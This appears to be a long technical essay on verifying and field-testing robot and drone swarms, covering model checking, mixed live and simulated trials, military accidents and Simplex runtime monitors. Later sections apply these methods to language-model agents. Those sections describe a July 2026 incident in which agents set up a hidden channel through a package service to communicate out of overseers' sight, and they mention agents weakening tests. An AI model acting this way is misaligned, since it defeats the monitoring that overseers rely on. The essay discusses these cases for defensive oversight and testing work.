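A proof about a swarm of 50 robots does not cover a swarm of 51. Testers need a result for every size, because a swarm may lose or gain members during a mission. One approach is to look for a cutoff, a swarm size such that a property proved up to that size holds for every larger swarm.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, developed a two-stage procedure. It begins with a single abstract swarm that represents swarms of every size. This model describes in full the few robots mentioned in the property being checked. For the others, it records only which states have at least one robot in them. With six states, there are 63 possible combinations of occupied states, whether the swarm has ten members or ten thousand.

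A property that holds for the abstract swarm holds for every real one, but a failure is inconclusive because the abstract swarm can do things that no real swarm could. For example, robots can keep leaving a state forever without emptying it, because the model does not include the number of robots in each state.

The second stage looks for a real swarm of a definite size that can reproduce all the relevant behaviour of the abstract one. If the procedure finds such a swarm and shows that adding members would not block that behaviour, that swarm's size is the cutoff. An ordinary model checker can then test each size up to the cutoff.

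This search may never finish. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable, which means that no program, however fast the computer, can determine for every system and property whether the property holds at all sizes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio accept that some swarms have no cutoff and that their method will work for only some of those that do.

For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the program took about nine minutes to establish a cutoff of three robots and 15 seconds to check a swarm of that size. The swarm failed the check. Because three is the cutoff, the algorithm cannot guarantee connection for any swarm of three or more robots on that grid. Checking five robots directly took 197 seconds, and checking seven exceeded the time limit, so direct checking was impractical for larger swarms.

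The result covers a thousand robots on a grid of 25 squares, which is possible only because the model has no collisions and any number of robots can share a square. It also doesn't measure how likely the failure is. In the counterexample, two robots set off east while one sets off west and never finds them again. If three robots each choose one of four directions at random, the chance that at least one is alone in its direction is 94%. With 50 robots, it is about 1 in 26,000. A large swarm could lose members in other ways, but proving that failure is possible at every size doesn't rule out its becoming very rare as the swarm grows, so a tester would have to estimate the failure rate separately.

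### Adding continuous time

Grid models leave out most of a robot's physics. Hybrid automata include some of it by combining a finite set of modes with quantities that change continuously, such as position, speed or battery charge. In each mode, equations describe how these quantities change, and conditions determine when the robot switches to another mode.

Schupp and colleagues tried this on robots that learn to flash their lights together, as some fireflies do, although no robot has an instruction to synchronise the group. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily from zero to one, at which point the robot flashes and resets the clock to zero. Every other robot then multiplies its own clock by a fixed factor and resets it too if the result is one or more. With a factor of 1.3, a robot whose clock reads 0.5 jumps to 0.65. A robot at 0.8 would reach 1.04, so it resets and flashes in step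 with the first robot from then on.

Because the quantities are continuous, the program cannot list the states one by one. Instead, it calculates regions that are certain to contain every state the robots can reach, making them slightly larger than necessary as a precaution. If no region contains a forbidden state, the robots cannot reach one. If a region does contain one, the robots may be able to reach it, or it may lie only in the extra margin.

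The straightforward version could handle at most seven robots and did not run far enough to show that they synchronised. For eight robots, rewriting the model without changing the behaviour it described cut the number of transitions from 58,728 to 1,032. After further improvements, the researchers proved synchronisation for 280 robots in under four minutes.

But those 280 robots all started with exactly specified clock readings. The rules involve no chance, so the swarm has essentially one possible run from a given start, and the proof is close to a single careful simulation. Formal verification is worth the effort when it covers many starting states at once. When Schupp and colleagues let each clock start anywhere within a range only a hundredth of a cycle wide, they could verify two robots, but with three the program ran for a minute without producing an answer.

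The example also includes little physics. The robots do not move, and every robot sees every flash, even when others stand in between. Hybrid automata can describe motion and limited sight, but each robot would then need more continuous variables, and the calculation was already difficult with one clock per robot.

### What a counterexample is worth

The Department of Defense guidebook lists the high initial cost of expertise and tools, and the computing needed for large systems, as drawbacks of formal verification. It also warns that the method may not suit "complex interactions with the physical world", which make up most of a drone swarm's behaviour. The models described above assume that radio range ends sharply, although real signals fade and messages get lost. Dixon and colleagues mostly used the same length for a robot's step, its radio range and the distance at which it avoids others.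 Real robots usually take short steps, detect obstacles somewhat farther away and communicate farther still.

The model checkers in these studies examined descriptions of the algorithm's rules, not the code that runs on the robots, so even a perfect model would miss errors in that code. If the routine that counts neighbours has a mistake, the proof still holds for the model but the real robots may leave the swarm. Static analysis can find some of these mistakes, though it usually examines one robot's program and not the group's behaviour. The guidebook sensibly treats formal proofs as one kind of evidence in an assurance case, alongside test results.

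Defenders of the method reasonably reply that counterexamples are useful even when proofs are not. Dixon and colleagues copied the starting positions and settings from their counterexamples into a separate simulation, with continuous movement and a space not limited to a small grid. They saw the same kind of failure in each case. A tester can check such a counterexample in an afternoon and discard it if it is an artefact of the model. A proof based on a wrong model is more dangerous, because testers may trust it and stop looking for failures.

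Dixon and colleagues also defend testing small swarms. They argue that two or three robots, the lower limit of what the algorithm should handle, are a harder test than a large swarm, in which a robot has many neighbours to keep it in touch. This is convincing for the loss of a single robot, but it does not help with problems that need more members. For example, they mention a related algorithm that makes a swarm drift towards a light. This emergent behaviour typically needs at least five robots, so a checker limited to three could not study it.

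The flaw in the alpha algorithm was also already known. Julien Nembrini had described it in a 2005 thesis and designed an improved algorithm to overcome it. The checks therefore show that the method can find a real fault in a swarm, but not that it finds faults that experienced engineers have missed. In *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, Dixon presents verification as an aid to design that is not meant to replace simulations or experiments with real robots.

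### Checking the rules around language-model agents

An engineer can draw the five states of a foraging robot's controller on a page, but a language model has far too many possible states to draw. An engineer could instead use logs to estimate how often an agent goes from writing code to testing it, and build a small probabilistic model from those estimates. The estimates would apply only to that language model, prompt and mix of tasks. The agent's next step may also depend on a message it read three hours earlier.

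Engineers can avoid this problem by leaving the agent's reasoning out of the formal model. They model only the parts of the system around it that follow fixed rules, such as who may edit which files, which messages the task board accepts and which steps a change goes through before it is merged. In the formal model, each agent may take any action its permissions allow, at any time. A proof that the group never breaks a rule then holds whatever the language model outputs, because the proof covers every permitted action.

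Take the twelve agents that maintain payroll software. Suppose the system merges any change that has passed the full set of tests, and the company wants to know that the main version has always passed them. A model checker could return this counterexample:

1. Two agents each copy version 7 of the software and write a change. One renames the field that holds an employee's tax code, and the other adds a report that uses the old name.
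2. Both changes pass the tests, each on top of version 7.
3. The system merges the renamed field, which produces version 8.
4. The system merges the report, which produces version 9. The report now looks for a field that does not exist.

Nobody has tested version 9, even though both changes passed and every agent followed its instructions. The company could fix the rule by requiring every remaining change to pass again on top of the new version after each merge. The checker could then confirm that no sequence of permitted actions leads to an untested main version.

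Counter abstraction can be applied to the changes that agents produce, because the merging rules often treat changes as interchangeable even though the agents are not. If each change is at one of six stages, 50 open changes have 3,478,761 possible combinations of counts, the same as 50 robots with six states each. A rule such as "no agent may approve its own change" depends on identity, so counts alone cannot represent it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's approach might help, because it keeps a few members in full and groups the others together. It could be especially useful where agents can start further agents during a job, provided that a cutoff exists.

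"Eventually" properties are much harder to prove. An agent that may review a change is also free to ignore it, so the checker will always find a run in which nobody reviews anything. To prove that every change eventually gets a review, the engineer has to assume that the agents keep doing their jobs. Dixon and colleagues similarly assumed that every robot keeps getting turns, which is reasonable for a motor that is switched on. But one of the main things a tester wants to find out about language-model agents is whether they keep doing their jobs.

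A model of permissions also cannot show whether a review was good, because an agent that approves a bad change is still acting within its permissions.

The July 2026 incident shows the risk of an incomplete model. If OpenAI had modelled only the channels it intended its agents to use, a checker would have proved that they could not communicate. The proof would have been correct for the model but not for the real system, where agents could leave text in the package service. If the model had included that fact, the checker would have found the channel easily, because one agent could write to the service and another could read from it.

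Testers of software agents have an advantage over testers of robots because permissions are already stored as data. A program can often build the model from the system's settings and rebuild it whenever they change. This reduces the risk that the model differs from the system, but the settings may not reveal every route. For example, a service meant only for downloading packages may also keep a record of requests that other agents can read. An engineer still has to look for such side effects and add them to the model.

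## Field trials and the gap between simulation and reality

A field trial exposes real machines to conditions that a simulation may leave out, such as wind, weak radio signals and wet ground. Engineers call the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the field the reality gap. Trials are the only direct way to measure it, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers run few of them and often combine the real machines with simulated ones.

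### Real drones among simulated ones

The Department of Defense guidebook calls this mixture live, virtual and constructive testing. Live elements are real systems in real places. Virtual elements are simulated but often have a person in control, such as a pilot in a flight simulator. Constructive elements are simulated and run by themselves. The guidebook advises testers to start with mostly constructive elements and add the others as the system matures. A team testing a 50-drone swarm might begin by simulating every drone, then fly three real drones with 47 simulated ones.

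Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, describe a system for running such tests safely. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed it with Pentagon funding and called it TACE, for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments. It works like this:

1. A ground station runs the simulated vehicles and works out which of them the real drone might be able to detect.
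2. It sends only those over the radio link, which saves bandwidth.
3. A program on the drone, the Stimulator, converts them into what the drone's sensors would have picked up.
4. The drone's own software reacts as if the vehicles were there.
5. A separate program on the drone, the Watchdog, compares the drone's actions with the safety limits and takes over the autopilot if the drone breaks one.

The limits include forbidden areas, a minimum distance from other real vehicles and a maximum bank angle. Safety staff can add or move a forbidden area during the flight. The Watchdog runs on the drone, so it keeps working if the radio link fails. When the link is busy, safety messages go first, and an emergency stop waits for at most one other message.

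The team flew TACE on a small drone at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center, in situations designed to make the drone break its limits. In one test, the drone kept clear of real vehicles while interacting with a simulated one. Scheidt and colleagues conclude that the Watchdog can prevent actions that range staff consider unsafe. They also write of "guaranteed safe testing", but a set of staged flights can't establish a guarantee.

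Mixed tests are particularly weak for swarms because emergent behaviour depends on how neighbours react, and the 47 simulated drones react according to a model that may be inaccurate. If real drones turn more slowly than the model assumes, the three real ones will fly among neighbours that turn faster than any they would meet in service. Testers can check for this by replacing simulated drones with real ones a few at a time. If the share of stationary drones changes between three real drones and twelve, the model is probably wrong in a way that affects the swarm's behaviour.

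The Watchdog also affects the evidence, because once it sends a drone to circle a safe point, testers cannot see what that drone would have done next, and its neighbours start reacting to a circling drone. Testers should count these interventions and analyse the affected runs separately.

### The cloakroom robots and the fire exit

The cloakroom study by Abeywickrama and colleagues measured the same swarm in simulation and in reality. Five robots, each 25 cm wide, worked in an arena 3.7 m square. Each robot wandered at random until it found one of three carriers, then lifted it from below and took it to a deposit area along one wall. Each run lasted 200 seconds. Robots were not allowed in an 85 cm by 185 cm zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed in the 50 cm wide buffer zone around it.

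The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one, and 5 with real robots. In the simple simulator, robots recognised every object perfectly and carriers vanished on delivery. The detailed simulator included friction, gravity and collisions, and it ran the same code as the real robots. Cameras around the arena tracked the real robots, so faults in the robots' own sensors could not distort the record.

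The swarm broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators and in the arena. These are the average times per run:

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |

From the detailed simulation alone, a developer would have known that the swarm needed fixing but would have underestimated how badly. Real results were about 1.6 times worse than simulated ones for the forbidden zone and four times worse for crowding in the buffer zone, so no single correction factor would have made the simulation match reality.

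The size of the gap is uncertain, though. There were only five physical runs, so one run in which a robot stayed in the forbidden zone throughout would add 40 seconds to the average, more than the entire 27-second difference for that zone. The cameras also lost track of robots underneath carriers. They had positions for between 79% and 90% of the recorded time, and one robot disappeared for almost 23 seconds. The zone times are also puzzling, because the team counted any robot in the forbidden zone as being in the buffer zone as well, yet in the detailed simulation the forbidden-zone time, 46 seconds, is longer than the two buffer-zone times combined.

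A rough calculation suggests that the robots' failure to obey the fire-exit rule was predictable from their controllers alone, though Abeywickrama and colleagues present the rule as a test of emergent behaviour that nobody could predict that way. The forbidden zone covers about 11% of the floor. If five robots wandered evenly over the whole floor, each ignoring the rest, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds per run. The figure for the real robots was somewhat lower, perhaps because they started on the other side of the room. The failure can therefore happen without any interaction between robots. They had no instruction to avoid the exit, and the team proposes putting a radio beacon there and programming them to keep away from it.

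Another result is a better candidate for emergence. In the simple simulation, robots avoided obstacles more often than they searched for, lifted or delivered carriers. A robot alone would have had only walls and carriers to avoid. The team worries that a swarm like this could get stuck, with every robot moving and none making progress. It plans to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

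### What averaging costs

The team also built a formal model of the swarm and checked about 55 properties of it, such as the probability that a robot enters the forbidden zone within a given time. Many formal models start from the robots' rules, but the team used counter abstraction and filled this one with simulation data, which ties it closely to the simulated robots. A robot was in the forbidden zone at 14 of 200 time steps in the model based on the simple simulator, and at 46 of 200 in the one based on the detailed simulator.

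Before building each model, however, the team averaged the data across all the trials. Suppose a robot blocks the exit throughout one trial in ten and stays away from it in the other nine. The average number of robots at the exit is then 0.1 at every moment. If the modeller rounds this to the nearest whole number, the exit looks clear, and if the modeller treats it as a probability, every trial seems to carry a small risk of a brief obstruction. Both versions miss the case that matters in a fire, where a robot stays in the doorway for over three minutes.

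Averaging also weakens the main advantage of model checking. The checker still examines every run that the model allows, but the model only summarises what the simulator has already done, so the check is unlikely to expose a failure that the simulations missed. Dixon's models of two and three robots could expose such a failure. The team could keep more of the variation by building a separate model from each trial, or from each group of similar trials, but this would take more computing.

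### From three aircraft to a hundred robots

Outdoor trials add radio problems. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Combs (2019) of the Air Force Institute of Technology tested a swarming algorithm first in models, then by running the flight software against a simulated aircraft, and finally on three real aircraft. Two days of flying produced 13 sets of data. On average, the distances between aircraft differed from the ideal by 5.61 metres, and the aircraft broke their separation limits less than 6.39% of the time. In the best cases, the figures were 0.27 metres and 0.43%.

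The aircraft sent each other five updates a second and lost 4.94% of them. Five losses in a row would leave an aircraft without news of a neighbour for about a second. If losses were independent, this would happen roughly once in eight days of continuous flight. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, such as when an aircraft banks and its wing blocks the antenna, so these gaps could be much more frequent. A simulator that drops 5% of messages at random would match the average loss rate but miss the long gaps that are most likely to break up a formation. Testers can avoid this by replaying the pattern of losses recorded on a real flight.

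Thirteen flights are also too few to rule out fairly common failures. A failure that appeared in none of 13 independent flights could still have a true rate as high as 21%.

Larger trials show why testers seldom have more flights than this. On 27 August 2015, a Naval Postgraduate School team flew 50 autonomous aircraft at once, five weeks after it had flown 30, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015). In *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016) report that they had to prepare four aircraft for every three that flew, or 67 for a flight of 50. At 20 minutes per aircraft, one crew would have needed more than 22 hours to check them all. The team cut each check to under 10 minutes and ran three stations in parallel, reducing the total to almost four hours.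 At one flight a day, an array of eight settings, each flown five times, would take 40 days.

The aircraft broadcast their positions ten times a second. Operators sent commands to the group, and the aircraft divided the roles among themselves. If an aircraft's software detected an unsafe combination of behaviours, it switched off the swarm programs and sent the aircraft to circle a safe position. The flight showed that a swarm of this size could take off, fly together and land, but a single flight could not show how often such a swarm would fail.

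Supervision was another limit. The team had found that its operators could not manage more than five or six aircraft with conventional controls. For the larger flights, one person monitored the health of all the aircraft and another directed the group's behaviour.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took this further in its OFFSET program, which developed swarms of air and ground robots for infantry fighting in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes six field experiments of increasing difficulty, the last at an army training site at Fort Campbell. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can, because one commander completed the missions with a swarm of that size. However, the commander's estimated workload often passed the threshold for overload. An overloaded person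 may finish a mission without noticing that some robots have wandered off, so mission success is a poor measure of supervision. Testers would learn more by timing how long the commander takes to notice a misbehaving robot.

### Failures in military trials

The Air Force's Golden Horde program tested bombs that share information and choose targets together. In December 2020 an F-16 dropped two. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), the bombs made contact with each other, detected a GPS jammer, correctly determined that it was not the most important target, and jointly selected two that ranked higher. But the bombs had been loaded with the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system and both bombs hit a failsafe point instead.

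The group's decision-making worked, but this was an ordinary configuration error that a check of the software version before take-off might have caught. The laboratory then began fixing its software processes, Inside Defense reported. A test with four bombs succeeded the following February, the Air Force Research Laboratory announced, and the final test, with six, also went as designed, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*. The program left little room for emergent behaviour because the bombs chose from a list of approved "plays" and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, would not find targets outside the criteria in their playbook.

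The US Navy had two accidents with drone boats off California in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, a boat under tow started its engine and capsized the support boat that was pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command" but did not clarify whether it came from a person or a technical fault (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

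Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In Manson's account, an operator on the dock accidentally removed a safety lock, and the boat went into autonomous mode. That mode required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the boat it was tied to. The Navy's statement supports only the part about an accidental command. If Manson's account is right, a sensible rule became dangerous because the operator activated it while the boat was tied to another.

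A month later, one drone boat stopped unexpectedly during a test. While officials were working on the software problem, a rival manufacturer's drone boat ran into it and rode over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites one anonymous source who attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The video described in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) shows the impact but not why the moving boat failed to turn.

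Testers investigating a case like this should separate what started the failure from what spread it. The stalled boat had an ordinary fault, but testers also need to ask whether the group should have coped with a boat that stops without warning. They can investigate this by recreating the event in simulation and repairing one thing at a time. If the collision goes away only when the stalled boat works, the moving boat probably has no adequate response to a stopped neighbour, and other boats that share its software may have the same gap. If the moving boat had a broken sensor or was under remote control, testers can infer less about the other boats from the collision.

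*Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that groups of autonomous systems can have weaknesses that tests of a single system will not expose. It calls for standards that cover behaviour as well as message formats, so that machines from different makers would, for example, automatically keep out of each other's way. The July collision fits the argument about group weaknesses, but the public evidence is too limited to count it as proof.

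None of these three failures is a clear case of emergent behaviour, but that doesn't show such behaviour is rare in military swarms. Golden Horde restricted it by design, and the towed boat was not working as part of a group. Reporting is also uneven, because a capsized boat attracts attention while a swarm that leaves a fifth of its area unsearched might appear only in an internal test report.

### When a surprise is the right answer

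Testers usually treat unexpected behaviour as a fault until someone explains it. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, a drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, thinks this habit will waste much of what autonomous aircraft can do. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) argues that an aircraft's behaviour can be correct even when it is unexpected, and that operators should judge it on its merits.

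Search gives the example of a patrol in which one corner of the permitted area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but an autonomous aircraft might cut across the corner and cover more ground, which could look like an error to someone expecting it to follow the boundary. He wants operators to have figures for the aircraft's reliability on each kind of task, partly from simulators, and a manual that helps them tell a clever move from a malfunction. He writes that the Air Force should buy ordinary remote-controlled drones if it won't allow any improvisation.

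His own flight experience also supports the opposite habit. On the autonomy software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, it only had to hold height and speed inside a marked area. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search took over and put the aircraft on a planned heading, because an unexpected turn could have caused a collision. In the air, a tester often has to intervene before having time to judge the behaviour. Testers can recreate the moment of takeover in simulation and let the behaviour run to its end to find out whether the aircraft would have been right.

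For a swarm, it helps to record whether testers predicted its behaviour separately from whether it succeeded. If a swarm meets its requirements in a way nobody predicted, its testers don't know why it passed, so they can't tell whether it will pass again in stronger wind or with ten more members. They should investigate these runs as well as the failures. Separate records also capture the opposite case, in which a swarm does exactly what its designers expected and still fails.

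Judging a trial on its merits requires criteria written down beforehand. The Department of Defense guidebook encourages exploratory trials, particularly for systems with emergent behaviour, and allows the success criteria to change during an experiment. That is reasonable for learning what a swarm can do, but safety limits should stay fixed, or a team may talk itself into accepting whatever the swarm did.

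### Releasing language-model agents in stages

A developer of language-model agents can build a mixed test more easily than a drone team can. For example, the company whose twelve agents maintain payroll software could give them real requests but apply their changes to a copy of the software that issues no payments. It could also have staff play difficult managers, and add scripted requests for rare situations.

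Testing AI agents on a copy of a company's payroll system differs from real use in its consequences more than in its physics. Nobody complains about a wrong payslip in the copy, so the agents never have to deal with the complaint. They may also notice that their actions have no effect. To find out how much this matters, the company has to let the agents do some real work in a limited release, which is the equivalent of a field trial.

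The company should measure the same things in the release as in the test, as the Bristol team did. Reviewers would have to read about 2,300 changes from each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of changes that weaken the tests. Given the cloakroom results, the company also should not correct every test figure by the same factor. It might find that single agents behave much the same in the release as they did in the copy, while problems between agents are several times more common.

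A limited release can miss group behaviour because it has too few agents. Suppose a supplier plans to run 10,000 agents for its customers and starts with 100, all using the same package service. The full release has a hundred times as many agents but about ten thousand times as many pairs that could affect each other. In the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents found each other through such a service, so a random hundred would have included only a handful of them, perhaps too few to keep a message board going. The supplier should therefore expand the release in several steps and check for changes in the agents' behaviour at each one. If it can show that one customer's agents cannot reach another's, the small release is much more informative, because each customer's team is then a separate trial of the full-sized group.

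The records also need to come from outside the group. The Bristol team used cameras instead of the robots' own position estimates, and a software company can use network logs and the code repository's history instead of the agents' accounts of their work. The company should still expect these records to miss some important activity. The cameras lost track of robots when they went under carriers to do their job, and logs are most likely to miss an agent using a service nobody thought to monitor. The company can estimate how much activity the logs capture by making some changes itself and checking how many appear.

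When agents from two suppliers work together, neither supplier's log covers the whole group. The suppliers would have to agree on shared job numbers and a common clock before release, because reconstructing the order of events afterwards is slow, as the July investigators found. Each shared log should also record the exact model, prompt and permissions in use. The Golden Horde team tested the wrong software by accident, and a company could as easily release a prompt it never tested.

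Independent measurement is most useful when the outsiders choose what to examine. The July investigators missed most of the group's activity while they had only the transcripts that OpenAI had selected. An outside evaluator of the payroll agents should draw its own random sample from the complete logs and count violations without seeing the company's figures. If the two counts differ, the company may have missed something, or the evaluator and the company may interpret the requirement differently.

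Some surprises in the release will be improvements. For example, the agents might stop merging changes on the day before payday, although nobody told them to. A reviewer who follows the advice in Search would approve, since the pause reduces the risk of a wrong payment. But if the company comes to rely on the pause, it should make it a written rule, because the next version of the model may not do the same.

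Early stages also make supervision look easier than it will be. One person can read every change from twelve agents for a week, but not from 1,200. While the agents still work on the copy, the company could give its reviewers the workload planned for the full release and measure how many planted errors they catch.

The order of release should depend on how easily the company can undo a mistake. A drone in trouble can circle while people decide what to do, and a team can often reverse a bad change to a report within minutes. Recovering wrong salary payments from 5,000 employees takes much longer, so the agents should start with reports and get access to pay calculations last.

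## Runtime assurance for groups of agents

Some failures will appear only in service, however carefully a team tests a swarm. Runtime assurance uses a trusted monitor that is meant to catch these failures before they do harm, such as the Watchdog program that protected the test drones at Aberdeen.

The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that it always responds to the same situation in the same way. Testers can put any algorithm inside the wrapper, including one that nobody can inspect, and can try riskier manoeuvres because the wrapper will intervene. The guidebook also lists drawbacks: monitoring uses computing power, the monitor itself needs verification, and the safety boundary may depend on many variables, which makes it hard to define and to check in real time.

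### How Simplex works

Many of these designs go back to Simplex, an architecture from the 1990s. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit the idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who is one of the paper's authors. Simplex has four parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network.
- The backup controller does much less, perhaps only braking or hovering, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe.
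- The monitor compares the system's current state with a safety boundary.
- The switching rule hands control to the backup near the boundary and returns it once there is enough margin.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a limit. Two drones 15 metres apart may still have the required separation and yet be certain to collide. Engineers therefore define a smaller set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the system is still in that set.

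Suppose two drones approach head-on at 10 metres per second each. Each can brake at 5 m/s² and takes 0.2 seconds to react:

reaction distance = 10 × 0.2 = 2 m

braking distance = 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 m

Each drone needs 12 metres to stop, so the override must trigger at a distance of 24 metres plus any separation the rules require. If the rules require 5 metres, it must trigger at 29 metres. If it triggered at 20 metres, each drone would still be moving at about 4.5 metres per second when they collided.

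Real monitors need slightly more distance because they check at intervals. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the advanced controllers could accelerate the drones towards each other for a tenth of a second before the next check. In the worst case, this raises the stopping distance from 24 metres to 28.3 and the trigger distance to 33.3. Speed has a larger effect because braking distance grows with its square. At 20 metres per second each, the drones would need 88 metres to stop instead of 24. They must also detect each other at the trigger distance, so a sensor range of 30 metres would be too short even for the slower pair.

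### Correcting commands

Switching replaces the advanced controller completely. A barrier certificate interferes less, because it changes only commands that would bring the system too close to the boundary. It uses a barrier function, a number that is positive in recoverable states and reaches zero at their edge. For two robots, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, use this one:

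h = √(4a(d − s)) − v

Here a is the braking rate of each robot, d the distance between them, s the required separation and v their closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop in time, ignoring reaction time, so h is how far their closing speed is below that limit. For the two drones above, h is 8.3 metres per second at a distance of 45 metres, 2.4 at 30 metres and zero at 25.

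The certificate limits how fast h may fall. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If a command stays within this limit, the program leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the program substitutes the closest permitted command, so a robot heading towards another might slow down slightly or veer to one side.

This suits the Robotarium, a facility where researchers remotely run their programs on real robots. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* that the facility has to protect its robots without overly restricting users' programs. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes ten small robots swapping positions with the certificates active. The mathematical proof behind this assurance applies only if the robots move and sense as the model assumes.

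### A monitor on every robot

A swarm has no central controller to correct every robot's commands together. In the distributed version of Simplex by Mehmood and colleagues, each robot has its own advanced controller, backup and monitor, and uses only its own state and what it senses of its neighbours. Two robots share the work of staying apart equally, so they don't have to negotiate. In the head-on example, each drone must stop within its own 12 metres.

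Mehmood and colleagues prove that if every robot runs this system and the group starts in a recoverable state, no two robots will ever come too close. The proof assumes that the robots are identical, sense their neighbours' positions and speeds accurately, and make their checks at the same time, although the researchers say they could relax the timing assumption. It also assumes that a safe command exists, even when a robot has neighbours on several sides and must satisfy a separate limit for each.

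The equal split becomes a weakness if one robot doesn't do its part. If one of the two drones brakes and the other flies on, the first will stop after 12 metres and the second will hit it. The first drone would need a backup that can move it out of the way.

The researchers tested the design on 15 simulated robots following Reynolds's flocking rules, which do not guarantee that robots avoid each other. Under those rules alone, the robots came too close to each other several times before the flock settled at around 40 seconds. From the same starting positions, the protected flock had no violations and settled at about 18 seconds. On average, the backup controlled each robot for 2.47% of the 50-second run, or about 1.2 seconds.

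This shows that protection need not disrupt a flock, but the margins were small. Two robots meeting at top speed needed 3.25 units of distance to stop with the required separation, and their sensors reached 4 units. The remaining 0.75 units gave them 0.15 seconds to react, less than the 0.2-second reaction time in the drone example. The team had not yet run the design on physical robots.

Engineers also often lack a backup controller that they can prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace that proof. In one case study, neural network controllers prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands. These checks let engineers use more capable backups, but they need an accurate model of how the aircraft will move.

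### Deadlock and hazards that no robot can detect

Suppose two robots with barrier certificates meet head-on in a corridor. For each robot, the permitted command closest to "drive forward" is to slow down and eventually stop. Neither breaks its safety limit, so they can stay there until their batteries run out. This is the same jam as in the narrow street, except that the safety system causes it. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, runtime assurance should help different systems work together by enforcing safety consistently on each platform, but here that consistent enforcement keeps both robots stuck.

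A barrier certificate can keep robots apart but cannot make them get past each other, because robots that wait indefinitely still satisfy the distance limit. Designers can add a right-of-way rule, or have robots wait for a random time and then step aside. In a corridor too narrow for robots to pass, one whole queue has to reverse, which requires coordination among more than two robots.

Deadlock is more likely when stopping is the only backup action. Bansal and colleagues report that an earlier design for self-driving cars could only order a full stop, which made the cars too cautious. In their version, the safety layer sends the advanced controller the constraint its plan broke and requests a new plan. The backup takes over only if the new plan is also unsafe. This should prevent many unnecessary stops, but it doesn't determine which of two cars goes first.

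Separate monitors suit collision avoidance because a swarm has no collisions if no two agents collide. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses a similar principle. Each component has a contract stating what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees, and together the contracts imply a property of the whole system.

Many collective properties are harder to split into limits for each robot. A robot can't tell from its neighbours whether fewer than 10% of the swarm is stationary, or whether the robots standing near it are blocking the only exit. Even if it knew, it might have to break the group limit. A robot about to hit someone has to stop, even if four of the swarm's 50 robots are already stationary and stopping brings the total to 10%. The collision limit must take priority, and the swarm has to respond to the group limit more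 slowly, for instance by sending new arrivals another way.

Robots that rely on neighbours to broadcast their positions must also allow for lost messages. If the two drones in the head-on example received no messages from each other for a second, as could have happened in Combs's three-aircraft flights, they would close by 20 metres. Their stopping distance would rise from 24 metres to at least 44. Such wide margins trigger more overrides and may leave a dense swarm too little room to carry out its task.

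### When the fallbacks fail together

Backups that work for a single machine can also conflict with each other. This happened in the ACAS X tests, where the three converging aircraft each followed a fallback that makes sense when the others go around it.

Fallbacks failed on a much larger scale in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, when a company launched 500 drones for a light show over the harbour. The show was scripted, so the drones were not a swarm in the sense used here, and they had no sensors for avoiding each other. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, describes the incident in detail.

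The drones met winds more than twice their published limit of 15.6 knots. Their three main fallbacks were to hold position, return to the launch site or land directly below. Any of these might save one drone with one fault. But in that wind the drones could not hold position, sending the whole group back would probably have caused collisions, and landing put them in the water. Within 20 seconds the control computer lost contact with almost 400 drones, many of them in holding mode and others returning or landing. The company lost 427 drones in the harbour.

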